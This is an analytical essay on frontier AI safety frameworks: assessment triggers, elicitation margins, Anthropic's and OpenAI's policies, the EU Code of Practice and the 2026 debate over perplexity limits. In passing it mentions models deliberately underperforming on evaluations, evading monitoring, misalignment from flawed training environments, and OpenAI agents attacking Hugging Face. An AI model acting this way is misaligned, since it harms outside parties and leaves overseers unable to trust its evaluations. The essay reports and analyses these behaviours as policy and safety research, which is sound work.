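The six-month condition covered improvements that effective compute leaves out, such as better prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. The condition applied to existing models as well as new ones, which makes sense because a new scaffold can make an old model more dangerous without changing its weights.

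#### Gains that fall between the two conditions

Because the conditions were separate, a model could come close to both without meeting either. For example, a model might have had 3.5 times the effective compute of the last one assessed, plus five months of elicitation progress equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. The combined gain would have been equivalent to a 17.5-fold increase, but the rule would not have required an assessment.

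Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the elicitation techniques they surveyed gave more than a fivefold gain. One new technique could therefore add more capability than the fourfold interval, and the developer might not assess the model again for months.

#### What the margin rested on

To account for later gains in capability, evaluators doing the full assessment had to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to forecast how much test results would rise before the next round of testing. Anthropic called these forecasts informal estimates and said it aimed to improve them until they could support judgments about risk.

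An earlier version of the policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer. Anthropic reviewed its compliance with that version in October 2024, and the policy's update log includes the review (Anthropic, 2026). According to the review, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict one confidently. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

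Even a well-measured sixfold buffer would have been narrow. If a developer tests at every fourfold increase, the buffer leaves a factor of only 1.5 for better elicitation, much less than the fivefold gain above.

According to the same review, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and some of the tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. With a shorter interval, a developer with a fixed number of experts may have to do each full assessment less thoroughly, so more frequent assessments are not necessarily safer.

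#### An easier task as a screen

Version 2.2 used a staged test for automated AI research. Anthropic considered it sufficient to show that a model could not independently do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would start testing for the research capability itself.

This meets Barnett and Thiergart's condition for a useful precursor better than a general benchmark does, because a model that can replace a researcher can presumably also complete such tasks. But the policy set a minimum standard for elicitation, including fine-tuning for tool use, only in the full assessment, so evaluators could have put less effort into eliciting the easier skill.

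### The version now in force

Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026 with version 3.0, which its update log calls a comprehensive rewrite. The policy is now at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Its section on timing no longer uses effective compute. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis of an individual model in two situations:

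- when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models

The regular reports cover all publicly released models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of these two kinds than models in an earlier report. Those internal models include, at a minimum, any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

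The new rule explicitly covers internal use, and it can account for reinforcement learning, tools and anything else that makes a model more dangerous. Its weakness is that it doesn't set a number for "significantly". Outsiders could ask whether a model had passed the old fourfold threshold, but now they have to trust Anthropic's judgment of whether the increase was significant. Anthropic needs some earlier test to make that judgment. For internal models, the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, so the public analysis can come well after the company starts using the model.

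The rule contains no elicitation margin. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the policy relies on arguments about risk instead.

#### When a threshold becomes hard to rule out

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

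*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports the second decision. Anthropic declared in a financial filing of November 10 that a revised version of this threshold had been met. The threshold concerns a doubling in the rate of AI progress because of automated research. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

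Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The decision also uses a forecast to add precautions, which is safer than using one to skip an assessment. If the forecast is too high, Anthropic adds precautions earlier than necessary, whereas skipping an assessment because of a forecast that was too low would do harm.

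### Automated scores and expert follow-up

#### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's internal advisory group can order a "deep dive" if a model reaches a preset score on an automated test, which the framework calls a "scalable evaluation". A deep dive can include tests by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organizations.

Besides new models, the framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance, and major changes to an existing model's release, such as publishing the weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it. An incremental update also qualifies if it is unexpectedly capable. These triggers cover many changes that a compute rule would miss, although someone first has to notice that an update is unexpectedly capable.

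OpenAI deals with the elicitation gap mostly by trying to shrink it. Its automated tests are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds. But the framework does not require OpenAI to base its cut-offs on a measured gap, and in the Astra case, even a strong early result took weeks to interpret.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. It also defines "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", set so that a model below the threshold in one round of testing should not reach the critical level before the next round.

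Suppose the critical level is 50 points on a fully elicited test. Training could add up to 12 points between two rounds of testing, and full elicitation could add up to 15 to the score on the early test. The alert threshold should be no higher than 23. If training speeds up and could add 20 points between rounds, the threshold should fall to 15, or Google DeepMind should test more often. The framework allows both responses.

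The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions dropped these figures and called for regular testing instead. None of the versions gives a measured elicitation gap that outsiders could use to check the size of the buffer.

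The alert has worked as intended at least once. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for hacking but had not reached the critical level. The company said it had sped up its work on safeguards because a later version might reach that level. This case isn't evidence, however, of how often the tests miss a capable model.

#### Developers behind the frontier

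METR's template for developers that trail the leaders relies on inexpensive tests. For these developers, a low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because other companies have already run full assessments on more capable models. A trailing developer can look up what those assessments found at a given benchmark score. Magic, a company that trains coding models, adopted a simple rule of this kind in 2024. It would start full tests for dangerous capabilities once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems.

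A single score like this works best for general-purpose models. A small model trained heavily on virology could score far below 50% in programming and still be dangerous. Borrowed data also becomes outdated as elicitation improves, so a score that was harmless with the weaker scaffolds of 2024 may not be harmless with the tools of 2026. The template lets each developer choose scores it is confident in, so how reliable the margin is depends on the developer's evidence.

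### The EU Code of Practice

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like these have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) formalizes the idea of a quick check followed by a full assessment. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so.

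The code's chapter on safety and security distinguishes two levels of effort. At the lighter level, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer) or affordances (the tools and permissions a model has). Each developer must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework.

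The lighter tests don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations. Those standards require enough elicitation to minimize the risk of underestimating the model, including when it deliberately underperforms, and to match what likely misusers could realistically achieve. If the lighter tests, monitoring after release or reports of serious incidents give cause for concern, the developer must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out the full process.

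A low score can postpone the full process, but the developer must complete it before placing the model on the EU market. The developer must also repeat the process if something materially undermines its earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable, for instance if further training or new tools make the model much more capable. These requirements matter because, under the cost-ratio rule, a developer can reasonably use a higher cut-off early on if a later assessment will catch most of the misses.

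The backstop is weaker for internal use. A company could use a model internally for months before releasing it, and only the lighter tests and their follow-up would apply during that time. The code sets no cut-off for these tests, so a developer that got a low score by using a plain prompt on a base model could put off further testing until it was ready to release the model.

The code also comes closer than any of the company policies above to requiring a measured margin. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. To know that accuracy, a developer would almost certainly have to compare early results with later, fuller ones. However, the code sets no minimum size for the margin and does not require full assessments of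 low-scoring checkpoints, which would be the only way to count how often early checks miss a capability.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

All these rules let each developer choose its own tests, so results are hard to compare across developers. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, or equivalently by pretraining loss, and use this measure to inform shared safety standards. He supported the proposal by publishing OpenAI's own figures.

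The proposal goes beyond triggering tests to limiting training itself. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's call for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (the same quantity as the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them today.

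That warning is the best argument for the measure. A large fall in loss shows that something has changed even if nobody has thought of the right test, whereas a test for hacking can reveal only hacking ability. The measure also works whether people or AI systems made the improvement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Altman hopes that developers can agree on common limits and thinks that discussing perplexity could further the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. Cotra welcomed the publication and described perplexity as a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

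#### The acceleration since early 2026

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The change in pace matters for any rule that schedules assessments by date. OpenAI's models would have taken about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. Six months now brings as much pretraining progress as three and a half years did before. A rule based on effective compute would bring the next assessment forward when progress sped up.

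It is unclear how long the faster rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, not a lasting change of pace. Either way, a developer that set its testing interval by past experience would have tested too rarely in 2026.

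The faster fall in loss also hasn't appeared in broader measures of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note on this mismatch, in which METR suggests that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it would not reflect that skill. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

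#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports these figures:

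| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

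Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarizes the argument that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to worsen the loss without making the model less capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some of the actual tokens zero probability, but could still be extremely capable.

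Finally, a limit on pretraining could push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods.

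Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

#### Comparisons between developers

Loss per token also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second splits it into 1,300, the first model's loss per token is 0.90 and the second's is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim raises this objection because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

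Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens would solve this problem by giving both models the same figure. Agreeing on the text is harder, because the models must not have trained on it, and a model trained heavily on code will do better on a sample of code. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of this kind. The choice of text made little difference in open models, at least, where Ivanov got nearly the same result with code, web pages and a mixture of other material.

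#### How much a loss rule would let through

Ivanov also estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. For 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov used each model's release date and its base model's loss to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval: 35% to 75%) would continue even if loss stopped falling.

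Ivanov doubts that the figure holds for the leading closed models, especially under a limit that gave developers a reason to concentrate on post-training. That incentive would probably increase the share. OpenAI's models also suggest a larger share. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A developer that ran a full assessment only after a clear fall in loss could have skipped it for most of the first reasoning models.

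Pachocki anticipated some of these objections. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki concedes, including progress outside pretraining and the lack of a link to practical evaluations. They still think limits on perplexity would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. They consider the measure harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a definite number.

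The lack of a link to practical evaluations is a serious problem for premise 1. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's window is extrapolated from recent progress and isn't based on a measured elicitation gap, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much a given base model could do with tools and expert effort.

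Much of the dispute is about using loss to limit training. The case for using it to trigger an assessment is stronger, because a developer has a powerful reason to game the measure if it must stop training at a certain loss, and a weaker one if it only has to run an assessment. Kaplan's figures show that a steady loss doesn't justify skipping an assessment, but a sudden fall could still be a good reason to start one early.

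### A waiting period before internal use

A developer could also drop the early score from the decision. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a framework for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, including testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. The proposals include a fixed waiting period between the end of a new model's training and the company's first use of it. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks the additional measurements could work with this waiting period.

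The main advantage of a waiting period is that it applies to every covered model, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off that could be set too high or a quick check that could clear a dangerous model by mistake. It also protects the time that thorough elicitation needs. In the current Anthropic policy, the 30-day limit for an internal model starts from a finding that the risk has risen, when the model may already be in use. A waiting period would put testing before use.

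The length of the period would limit how much evaluators could do. METR and Anthropic's 2025 policy both allowed about a month for a full assessment, and OpenAI needed about four weeks to confirm Astra's cybersecurity rating, so a two-week period would have ended too early. It would make sense to base the length on how long past assessments took to find their most important results, and to extend it if the tests were still revealing new abilities at the end. Even enough time would not guarantee a thorough assessment, since a developer could wait a month and run only its usual automated tests.

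A waiting period also starts too late for some dangers. A model can do harm during training or evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Companies may also disagree about when training ends. If a developer continues reinforcement learning on a model its staff already use, either each update starts a new waiting period or most updates fall outside the rule. The developer would need something like the fourfold rule to decide which updates start a new period.

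Every harmless model would be delayed too, which would slow work at a company whose researchers depend on its newest models. A developer could shorten the delay without exempting any model by using in-training checks to plan the assessment, so that the right experts and test materials were ready on the day training ended.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. Amodei announced the pause along with the proposal. A pause in release gives evaluators more time before the public gets a model, but does not by itself delay the model's use inside the company.
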